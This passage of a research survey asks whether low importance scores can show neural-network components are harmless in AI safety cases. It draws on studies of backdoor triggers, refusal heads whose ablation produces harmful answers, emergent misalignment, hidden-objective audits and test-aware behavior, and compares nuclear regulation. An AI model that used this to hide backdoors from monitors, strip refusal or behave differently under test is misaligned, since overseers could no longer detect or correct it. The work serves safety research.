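A trigger's rarity can also weaken the tools analysts use to look for it. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, trained two versions of sparse autoencoders on the activations of Gaperon models. Triggered examples made up about 0.02% of the autoencoders' training text in the first version and about 1% in the second. The team then removed the features that seemed related to the French trigger in layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model. At best, this lowered the share of triggered prompts that made the model switch to French by 38 percentage points with the first version and by 79 with the second. The backdoor was the same in both cases, but the first version's training text had too few triggered examples for the autoencoder to represent it well.

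They also trained autoencoders on text without any triggers, which is closer to the position of an auditor who suspects a backdoor but does not know its trigger. In layer 15, these autoencoders still found features that could switch a clean prompt to French or German more than 90% of the time. But when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaced the original activations, the French trigger worked on only 16% of prompts and the German one on none, even with no features removed. The autoencoders had learned how the model changes language but had lost the signal that the trigger uses. In layer 26, the triggers mostly still worked after reconstruction, and removing features cut the French rate from 75% to 39% and the German rate from 92% to 39%, so it is possible to find part of a backdoor without knowing its trigger.

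A feature may respond to the trigger without influencing the behavior. In one attention layer, Antoun and colleagues found a feature that identified triggered prompts perfectly, but removing the selected features there had no effect. The features that controlled the behavior were in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. In one run, removing them cut the French rate from 82% to 3%. The attention feature may be irrelevant to the behavior, or it may be redundant because other layers carry the same information. Removing features from one place at a time can't rule out redundancy.

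An analyst can also underestimate features by testing them one at a time, as the German trigger shows. Removing the selected features in one layer lowered the rate of German continuations from 92% to zero. Yet in a sweep over the layers, adding a single feature to a clean prompt produced German at most 1% of the time. An analyst who relied only on the second test would have dismissed every feature, as with the members of an AND pair. Antoun and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that the model saw little German in training and needs more than one feature to produce it.

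Some methods find phrases that are close to a trigger but don't activate the behavior. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests a copy of the *Sleeper Agents* setup, a Llama-2-7B model that repeats a hostile phrase when the prompt begins with a marker for deployment. The search ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest, but none of them triggered the behavior. Ablating components on these phrases would probably still show little effect on the hostile output, because the phrases don't produce it. But they give an analyst a good idea of what to try next.

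### Heads and weights behind refusal

The components that make a chat model refuse dangerous requests matter for safety because harm follows if they fail. They are also a natural test of dilution, since ordinary benchmarks rarely call for a refusal.

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, tested two chat models on three sets of harmful requests. In Llama-2-7b-chat, disabling a single attention head chosen separately for each request raised the share of harmful answers from 4% to 64%. One head contains about 0.006% of the model's parameters. In Vicuna-7b, the share rose from 27% to 55%. When they tested all 1,024 heads of Llama-2 individually, most had a negligible effect on refusal.

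They also measured the model's performance on five ordinary tests of reading comprehension and reasoning, and found little change. The study therefore has both measurements that a convincing example needs. It is a case of dilution over contexts, because a ranking based on the five tests would put these heads low even though they have a large effect on whether the model refuses.

The result depended heavily on how the researchers disabled the heads. For heads chosen over a whole dataset, one kind of ablation raised the share of harmful answers by 63 to 68 percentage points on average. Another, close to ordinary zero ablation, raised it by 0 to 2 points. The two kinds of ablation selected almost entirely different heads, so these figures are not for the same components. Zhou and colleagues suspect redundancy, and warn that some safety heads may be "mistakenly judged as unimportant" because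 their influence persists after ablation. Disabling up to five heads at once using the second method also made no difference, so if redundancy is the reason, the backup components must be outside those groups.

Boyi Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, searched for weights that matter for refusal but not for ordinary tasks. They found that these weights made up about 3% of the parameters in Llama-2 chat models, and that removing them made the models unsafe but left them useful. This is another case of dilution, because the search excluded weights that score high on ordinary tasks. The result shows that refusal-specific weights exist in models that nobody had deliberately sabotaged.

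Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, found a similar concentration in four chat models from the Llama and Qwen families. They tested 50 harmful requests and used a second model to judge the answers. Disabling a moderate number of heads, such as 50 of the 1,024 in Llama-3-8B, substantially increased harmful answers. Disabling more heads in one Qwen model made its answers increasingly vague. With 200 heads disabled, the model began 46% of its answers by saying it was not sure what the user meant, so a fall in harmful answers at that stage would reflect confusion rather than a recovery of safety.

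Huang and colleagues then trained models to spread refusal over more heads. These models resisted several jailbreaks considerably better and kept their general usefulness. This improves safety but makes attribution harder, because one head may now compensate for the loss of another, as in the OR pair. Someone who ranked the heads of such a model one at a time could conclude that none matters for refusal, even with harmful requests in the test set.

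### Rarely used experts

In mixture-of-experts models, the router may rarely choose some experts, which makes them similar to idle neurons. *SAFEx* (2025) describes earlier work, *BadMoE*, in which attackers used these dormant experts to plant a backdoor. Such an expert's average effect on ordinary inputs would be small because the router would rarely choose it.

*SAFEx* itself concerns refusal. It identifies small groups of experts and reports how often four models refused harmful requests before and after the researchers disabled them:

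| Model | Experts disabled | Routed experts in the model | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 | 6,144 | 93.6% | 71.6% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B-Chat | 5 | 1,440 | 87.4% | 65.0% |
| deepseek-moe-16b-chat | 5 | 1,728 | 85.2% | 64.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 2 | 256 | 70.8% | 51.2% |

The drops in refusals are large for so few experts. In Qwen3, a less carefully chosen group of 15 experts lowered refusals only to 86.6%, so the choice of experts matters more than their number. But the models still refused most of the requests they had refused before.

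Unlike dormant experts, these would be revealed by a simple count of activations on harmful requests, because the researchers picked them from the experts most often active on such requests. *SAFEx* gives no scores on ordinary tasks with the experts disabled, so it is unclear whether they look unimportant there. The results show that safety can depend on a few experts, but they are weak evidence for dilution and no evidence for sign cancellation.

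### What compression loses

Compression is another test, because it often removes the weights that seem to matter least. If weights with low average importance never mattered, the compressed model would behave like the original on every input.

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Sara Hooker and colleagues (2019) showed that removing a large share of the weights from image classifiers caused only a small change in overall accuracy, but the damage was concentrated on a narrow subset of images, many of them unusual or difficult. An average easily hides this kind of damage. If a type of image makes up 1% of the test set and accuracy on it falls from 80% to 40%, that drop lowers overall accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points.

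Language models can become less safe in the same way. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong et al., 2024) tested compressed models on eight aspects of trustworthiness, such as toxicity, fairness and privacy. Removing half the weights degraded trustworthiness considerably. Storing each weight in 4 bits, which keeps all the weights but makes them less precise, largely preserved it. By contrast, *Pruning for Protection* (Hasan et al., 2024) found that removing up to 20% of the weights made some chat models more resistant to jailbreaks, with little or no loss on standard benchmarks.

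In both directions, weights with low scores affected safety more than ordinary benchmarks suggested. Dilution could explain this, but so could redundancy, since pruning removes many weights at once and some of them may have been redundant with each other. These studies cannot separate the two explanations, and they do not identify particular weights that cause harm.

### Harmful behavior with large, findable causes

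Other research suggests that the causes of harmful behavior often have large effects and are not especially hard to find once the test set contains the behavior. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) found that refusal in 13 open chat models depends largely on one direction in the model's activations. Huang and colleagues used that direction to find their safety heads. The Matryoshka ranking described earlier likewise identified 1% of weights with a very large effect on refusal.

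The same appears to be true of some unintended behavior. Models trained on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, can start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, a phenomenon called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) compared a model's features before and after such training and found a handful that correspond to misaligned characters. One of these, a "toxic persona" feature, controlled the behavior most strongly. Strengthening it made a normal model misaligned, and weakening it reduced the misalignment. On ordinary text, the feature responds mainly to quotations from morally dubious characters, so an average over everyday prompts could easily miss it, but comparing the two models on relevant prompts revealed it.

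Some backdoors also have conspicuous causes. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) found that disabling a single attention head reduced a backdoor's success rate by 38% to 60%, depending on the type of trigger. That is far more than any early head contributed in Gaperon. The two studies used different models, triggers and measures, so it is not clear why one backdoor was so much more concentrated. A follow-up to *Sleeper Agents*, *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), found that a linear classifier on the backdoored models' activations predicted almost perfectly when they were about to misbehave, even without examples of the trigger in its training data. But it detects the misbehavior only on inputs that contain the trigger, so it is more useful for monitoring a deployed model than for ruling out a backdoor before deployment.

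Audits come closest to the situation a safety argument must address, because the auditors do not know what they are looking for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue the concealed goal of exploiting known errors in the system that rated its answers. Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with the model. The three with access to its weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only exchange messages with it, failed. The successful teams combined several methods, including searches of the training data and of sparse autoencoder features. Their success is encouraging, but it does not show that an attribution ranking would have put the responsible components near the top.

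These findings are compatible with dilution. Researchers found the large causes of refusal and emergent misalignment using prompts on which the behavior occurred or could occur. The heads that Zhou and colleagues studied are an especially clear example because they look dispensable on reading tests but crucial on harmful requests. The evidence is probably also biased towards causes that are easy to find. Researchers can study a behavior only after noticing it, and a behavior trained into a model on purpose may be more concentrated than one that develops unnoticed.

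### No clear case of harmful sign cancellation

None of these studies isolates sign cancellation in a component behind a harmful behavior. To do that, a study would have to find a component whose strong effects for and against the harm nearly cancel when averaged.

The best evidence of opposing effects in these experiments is doubtful. When Kulumba and colleagues patched the feed-forward blocks of the middle layers individually, most had effects of −5% to −20%, as if they counteracted the switch to French. But the researchers attribute these negative effects to the patching itself, because the patched activation does not fit the corrupted text around it.

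The lack of examples is weaker evidence than it might seem, because many of the studies used scores that cannot cancel when averaged. *Fine-Pruning* ranked neurons by an activation that is never negative, and *SAFEx* counted how often the router chose each expert. Zhou and colleagues scored heads for individual requests with a KL divergence, while Huang and colleagues took an absolute value for each request. Such scores are a sensible way to avoid missing a component, but they leave no signed average in which a misleading zero could appear.

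Zeng and colleagues averaged each feature's signed change in contribution over inputs, then took the absolute value to choose the top features. They would therefore have left out any feature whose effects cancelled across inputs. Taking absolute values before averaging, on the same data, would show whether their models contain any such features.

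## What a safety argument can infer from low importance

Researchers don't yet agree on how often low scores mislead, but developers still have to decide whether to release their models. One way to justify that decision is a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), following older safety-critical industries, defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), organizations often use safety cases when they decide whether to build, deploy or license a system. A safety case can use low-scoring components in at least four ways, each of which relies on a premise that is easy to leave out.

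### Four inferences and their missing premises

An analyst may conclude that a circuit explains a behavior, so the rest of the model can be ignored. This assumes that the rest does nothing relevant on any input the safety case covers, but the usual evidence is only that the circuit closely matches the model on test prompts. Dilution is the main threat to this inference. The GPT-2 circuits described earlier matched the model's correct answers far better than its errors, and worst-case searches find prompts where circuit and model disagree far more than usual. If the analyst chose the circuit by signed averages, it may also be missing an important component whose positive and negative effects cancelled out.

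Developers may also want to monitor only the important components during deployment, since recording everything takes a lot of resources. This assumes that any harmful behavior will visibly affect components that ranked high beforehand. Dilution can make this assumption false too. In the backdoored news classifier, a monitor chosen from ordinary text would have left out the feature that stayed idle until the trigger appeared. But the trigger also strengthened a feature the model normally uses, and monitoring that feature might have revealed the attack. Omitting a harmful component is therefore a problem only if none of the monitored components reveals the harm.

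Pruning unimportant components adds no new risk only if components that do little separately also do little together, and do little on prompts that the pruning data lacks. The first condition may not hold when components are redundant, because pruning can remove both members of an OR pair. The second can fail because of dilution, as with the Llama-2 refusal heads that hardly affected five ordinary tests. The developer can at least test the pruned model directly, and it would be a mistake to rely on the original model's safety results instead of repeating the tests.

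Finally, removing the high-scoring components for a dangerous capability eliminates it only if nothing left in the network can take over. Backup components, like the heads described earlier, can score near zero as long as the main ones work.

Redundancy matters for unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) suggests that understanding a model's mechanisms could help verify that unlearning worked. Showing that the original components no longer function would not be enough, because other components may hold the same knowledge. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) propose testing for the knowledge itself by fine-tuning the model on related questions and checking whether it relearns the facts. They also warn that many dangerous strategies do not depend on specific facts,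 so erasing knowledge can only be part of a safety case.

### How far a small average limits large effects

A low score does support a limited conclusion if the analyst averages absolute effects. Suppose an analyst ablates one component on n prompts, and the absolute change in the output averages ε. The changes then add up to nε. If k of the prompts have a change of τ or more, those prompts alone contribute at least kτ. So kτ ≤ nε, which means

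k/n ≤ ε/τ.

This is a case of Markov's inequality. For example, let ε = 0.0001 and τ = 10. If the output is the logit difference between a harmful answer and a safe one, a change of 10 multiplies the odds of the harmful answer by about 22,000. The inequality allows a change this large on at most 1 prompt in 100,000. If the same average held for a service that receives a billion prompts a day, a change this large could occur on up to 10,000 of them.

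No better bound is possible from ε alone, because the dilution example near the start reaches this one exactly. In that example, a component adds 10 on 1 prompt in 100,000 and nothing on the rest.

A signed average doesn't bound the size of a component's effects, because large positive and negative effects can cancel. It is enough only if the analyst can show that all the nonzero effects have the same sign, because the signed and absolute averages then have the same size.

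The figure of 10,000 prompts a day also assumes that ε is the true average over all the prompts users send, but an analyst has only a sample. Suppose the average absolute effect is again 0.0001 in a sample of 1,000 prompts. The effects then add up to 0.1, so no tested prompt can have an effect of 10. By the 3/n rule from the discussion of sampling, finding no effect that large in 1,000 random prompts shows with 95% confidence only that such effects occur on fewer than about 3 prompts in 1,000, which is 3 million prompts a day if users send a billion.

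Even a lower average score, such as 0.000001, on the same 1,000 prompts would still allow 3 million large effects a day, because the number of prompts limits what the analyst can conclude. To support the claim of 1 in 100,000, the analyst would need the roughly 300,000 random prompts calculated earlier, with no large effect among them. The confidence bound from AtP\* does not replace these prompts, since it limits a signed average and is least reliable when effects are rare.

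### Other inputs and groups of components

Deployment prompts also differ from test prompts. Suppose no kind of prompt is more than K times as common in deployment as in the test distribution. Large effects can then be at most K times as common, so the bound becomes Kε/τ. With K = 1,000, the limit rises from 1 in 100,000 prompts to 1 in 100, or 10 million prompts a day. If users send a kind of prompt that never occurs in the test distribution, no finite K works, so there is no bound.

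A small K is hard to justify for a general-purpose model. *Safety cases for frontier AI* predicts that such models will often be widely used for open-ended purposes. Attackers also look for unusual prompts and can reuse any that work as often as they like.

The bound weakens further when a safety argument excludes many components at once. Suppose each of 1,000 components has an average absolute effect of 0.0001. If their effects are additive, the joint effect averages at most 0.1, so ablating all of them could change the output by 10 or more on up to 1 prompt in 100. With 100,000 such components, ablation could change the output that much on every prompt.

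If the components interact, their separate scores do not bound their joint effect, as the OR pair shows. An analyst can instead ablate the whole group and apply the inequality to the group's effect. But a small group effect does not imply small individual effects, because these can cancel, as they do in the XOR pair. A claim about a group therefore needs measurements of the whole group and of smaller sets within it.

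### Low-significance parts in nuclear plants

US nuclear regulation offers a precedent for treating parts differently according to an importance score. Many parts of a nuclear plant must meet special requirements for quality assurance, testing and reporting. Since 2004, the rule 10 CFR 50.69 has let operators relax some of these requirements for parts with low safety significance.

The rule, *Risk-informed categorization and treatment of structures, systems and components* in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), requires operators to evaluate the change in risk and have reasonable confidence that any increase is small. They must classify entire systems rather than selected parts. Low-significance parts stay in the plant, and operators must still inspect and test them and correct faults. Low importance therefore justifies less stringent treatment, but does not allow operators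 to ignore or remove a part.

The rule sets no numerical thresholds. These come from the Nuclear Energy Institute's *10 CFR 50.69 SSC Categorization Guideline* (2005), an industry method that the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, considers acceptable. The method uses a probabilistic risk assessment, which models possible accidents and estimates how often they would damage the reactor core. Two importance measures summarize each part's role:

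- Fussell-Vesely importance is the share of the core damage frequency that comes from accidents involving the part's failure. The threshold is 0.005.
- Risk achievement worth is the factor by which the core damage frequency would rise if the part were unavailable. The threshold is 2.

A part that exceeds either threshold is a candidate for high safety significance. A separate threshold of 20 applies to the failure of several parts from a common cause. The guideline's example is a valve, A, with two similar valves, B and C. The core damage frequency would rise by a factor of 1.7 if A alone were unavailable, which is below the threshold of 2. But it would rise by a factor of 54 if all three valves failed to open from a common cause, so all three count as significant. Valve A also exceeds the Fussell-Vesely threshold, because the scores of its six failure modes add up to 0.011, though none reaches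 0.005 alone.

The method also guards against dilution. Operators assess each part separately for internal events, fires, earthquakes, other external hazards and shutdown, because a combined score can hide a part that matters for only one of these. Suppose a part has a Fussell-Vesely importance of 0.3 for fires and none for other hazards, and fires account for 1% of the total risk. Its combined score is 0.003, which is below the threshold. The protection is only partial, because experts can still use the low combined score as a reason to classify a part that matters only in fires as not significant.

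After scoring each part individually, the operator does a joint sensitivity study. The operator raises the failure rates of all the low-significance parts in the risk model together, for example by a factor of 3 to 5, and checks that the total risk stays within the regulator's guidelines. This can reveal redundancy that doesn't show up in the individual scores. If an accident requires two independent parts to fail, tripling both failure rates makes the accident nine times as frequent. If the total risk is too high, the operator may have to lower the Fussell-Vesely threshold, for instance to 0.0025, and classify the parts again.

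An expert panel makes the final classification. Its members must cover risk assessment, safety analysis, plant operation, design engineering and systems engineering. They can move a part from low to high significance if their experience suggests that the analysis missed something. They cannot move a part from high to low if the main risk assessment or the check on layers of protection found it significant, although they can send a faulty evaluation back. The check on layers of protection assumes that the part and any identical backups of low significance all fail, and tests whether other equipment still maintains the key safety functions.

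### Criticism of the nuclear scores

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the NRC, supported the use of these scores but repeatedly warned about their limits. In *Proposed Plans for Developing Risk-Informed Revisions to 10 CFR Part 50* (1999), the committee imagined a plant where a dangerous event occurs once in 100 years and a protection system fails one time in 100. The core damage frequency is then 1 in 10,000 per year. The system has a Fussell-Vesely importance of 1 and a risk achievement worth of 100.

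If the analyst adds an earthquake risk of 1 in 1,000 per year that is unrelated to this system, the scores fall to 0.09 and 10. The system is as reliable as before, and the plant depends on it just as much when the dangerous event occurs. The lower scores still exceed the thresholds, but the same addition could push a less important system's scores below them.

The committee also pointed out that adding several backup systems would greatly reduce the risk but leave the original system's scores at 1 and 100. The scores are ratios, so the same value can represent very different amounts of risk at two plants. Rankings of network components have a similar weakness, since we can't tell from a low rank how large a component's effect is.

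In *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), the committee noted that parts that are insignificant individually may be significant as a group. It also found that operators used different thresholds, and that how these choices related to the core damage frequency was unknown. Cheok, Parry and Sherry (1998) had reported in *Use of importance measures in risk-informed regulatory applications* that there was no simple relationship between the importance of single components and that of a group.

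The joint sensitivity study is supposed to deal with groups. An early draft of it suggested raising failure rates by a factor of 2 to 5, but in *Proposed Rulemaking and Associated Guidance for Risk-Informing the Special Treatment Requirements* (2002), the committee called the justification for these factors weak and noted that a plant in Texas had used a factor of 10. It added that a large majority of parts were classified without any numbers from a risk assessment, so the panel's judgment mattered more than the precise thresholds suggest.

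In a more recent dispute over rare failures with severe consequences, NRC staff objected that a proposed method for classifying pipes multiplied the frequency of an accident by the severity of its consequences. Under that method, a pipe could be rated low in significance even if its rupture was certain to damage the core, as long as the rupture was expected only once in 100 million years. The methods the NRC had approved earlier considered only the consequences.

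Multiplying by frequency is reasonable if the frequency is known and stays the same. A hidden trigger in a language model meets neither condition, because an attacker who knows the trigger can use it at will. For such behavior, considering only the consequences is better.

Another option is to start from what is sufficient for safety. *Applying risk models to formulation of safety cases* (Youngblood, 1998) compares importance measures with Top Event Prevention Analysis, which uses success paths, the combinations of working parts that prevent an accident. An AI developer could similarly rely on safeguards that would prevent harm whatever the unexamined components do, so the importance of those components would matter less.

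The nuclear precedent does not show how to handle sign cancellation. In a typical plant risk model, the failure of a part never makes the plant safer, so all effects have the same sign. Engineers also know what each part is for and can list many of the accidents in which it might fail, while analysts of neural networks start without most of this knowledge. Nuclear operators have these advantages and still do not rely on low individual scores alone, so it would be odd for AI developers to ask for less evidence about components they understand less well.

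### What safety cases ask of interpretability

Clymer and colleagues divide the arguments in an AI safety case into four kinds. A developer can argue that the system cannot cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it, that it behaves reliably even though it could cause harm, or that trustworthy AI advisors consider it safe. Interpretability can support the arguments about control and reliable behavior, for example by showing that a model is not secretly reasoning about when it could misbehave without being caught.

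This claim is demanding because, as Clymer and colleagues point out, it means that no dangerous reasoning occurs "anywhere inside the model", and interpretability tools may not have high enough resolution to establish that. They consider interpretability arguments potentially strong but rated their practicality in 2024 as only weak to moderate. Because of dilution, low average scores cannot establish that dangerous reasoning is absent.

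Rare effects matter because the required level of safety is high. Clymer and colleagues give a 0.1% chance of catastrophe over the deployment period as an example of an acceptable risk. If each of the 10,000 prompts a day that the bound allows had a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to a catastrophe, the chance over a year would be about 0.4%, four times that limit. Most large effects on an output presumably would not lead to catastrophe, but a developer would need evidence for this beyond the attribution score.

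Later work also treats interpretability as supporting evidence. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* suggests using it in safety cases to identify representations of concepts such as deception, and lists as a research goal developing methods that find flaws better than tests from outside the model. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider it unclear whether current methods are good enough for the failures that behavioral tests handle badly. They list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks. Critics in other industries similarly say that safety cases can create a false sense of assurance.

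Developers also report interpretability evidence in system cards, which they publish about new models. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), Anthropic described suppressing internal representations related to recognizing a test, to see whether the model's good behavior depended on recognizing the test. Misbehavior increased in some cases. The experiment is informative because the researchers changed something inside the model and measured a harmful behavior. Interpreting the result does not require assuming that the rest of the model is unimportant.

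No published safety case or system card appears to rest on the claim that low-scoring components are harmless. Clymer and colleagues provide a framework with examples, not a safety case for a real model. The claim is more likely to enter an argument unnoticed. If a developer reports that analysts studied the most important features and found nothing alarming, readers may feel reassured about the whole model, although the analysts studied only the features the ranking selected.

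### Tests for a claim of low importance

To make the claim openly, a developer would first have to state it precisely. They might claim, for example, that ablating a given group of components changes the logit difference between sabotaged and correct code by less than 1 on at least 99.999% of coding requests. This version specifies the output, the components, the inputs and the size of effect that matters, so others can try to refute it.

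The developer should then measure the effects by actually ablating or patching components, on prompts where the harmful behavior could occur. They should report the largest absolute effect and how often effects exceed the chosen limit, as well as the average. They should also disable components in more than one way, because one method revealed the refusal heads in Llama-2 and another missed them almost entirely.

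The developer should also search separately for prompts on which the supposedly unimportant components have the largest effect. An ordinary search for harmful outputs is less suitable, because the important components may cause most of the harm it finds. If the developer finds no prompt on which the supposedly unimportant components have a large effect, they can report how much effort went into the search, but this does not prove that no such prompt exists.

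Tests for redundancy and cancellation require different groups of components. The developer should ablate all the low-scoring components together, then smaller random groups of them, and repeat this with some high-scoring components disabled to reveal backups. Ablating thousands of components may damage the network so much that the result means little. A gentler test, closer to the nuclear sensitivity study, is to move all the low-scoring components' activations part of the way towards their averages and check for a disproportionate change in harmful behavior.

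A developer who claims that pruning is safe or that a capability is gone also has to test the modified model. This includes trying to restore the capability by fine-tuning, because a backup component may need only a little training to take over.

The scoring method needs its own test on models with known hidden behavior. Clymer and colleagues describe a suitable testbed. Evaluators train one model that misbehaves on a narrow set of inputs and another that is more consistently harmless, and developers have to tell them apart using only inputs on which both behave the same. The evaluators could also check whether the method gives low scores to the components behind the planted behavior. If it never did so in 30 independent trials, they could be 95% confident that its error rate on similar behavior is below about 10%. Behavior that develops unnoticed in ordinary training may be harder to find.

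Some checks have to continue after release. A developer could record when a low-scoring component's activation leaves the range seen in testing, which would have revealed the idle feature in the news classifier as soon as the trigger appeared. Further training can also change which components matter, so developers need to repeat the measurements for each new version of the model. Nuclear operators must similarly review their classifications at least once every two refueling outages.
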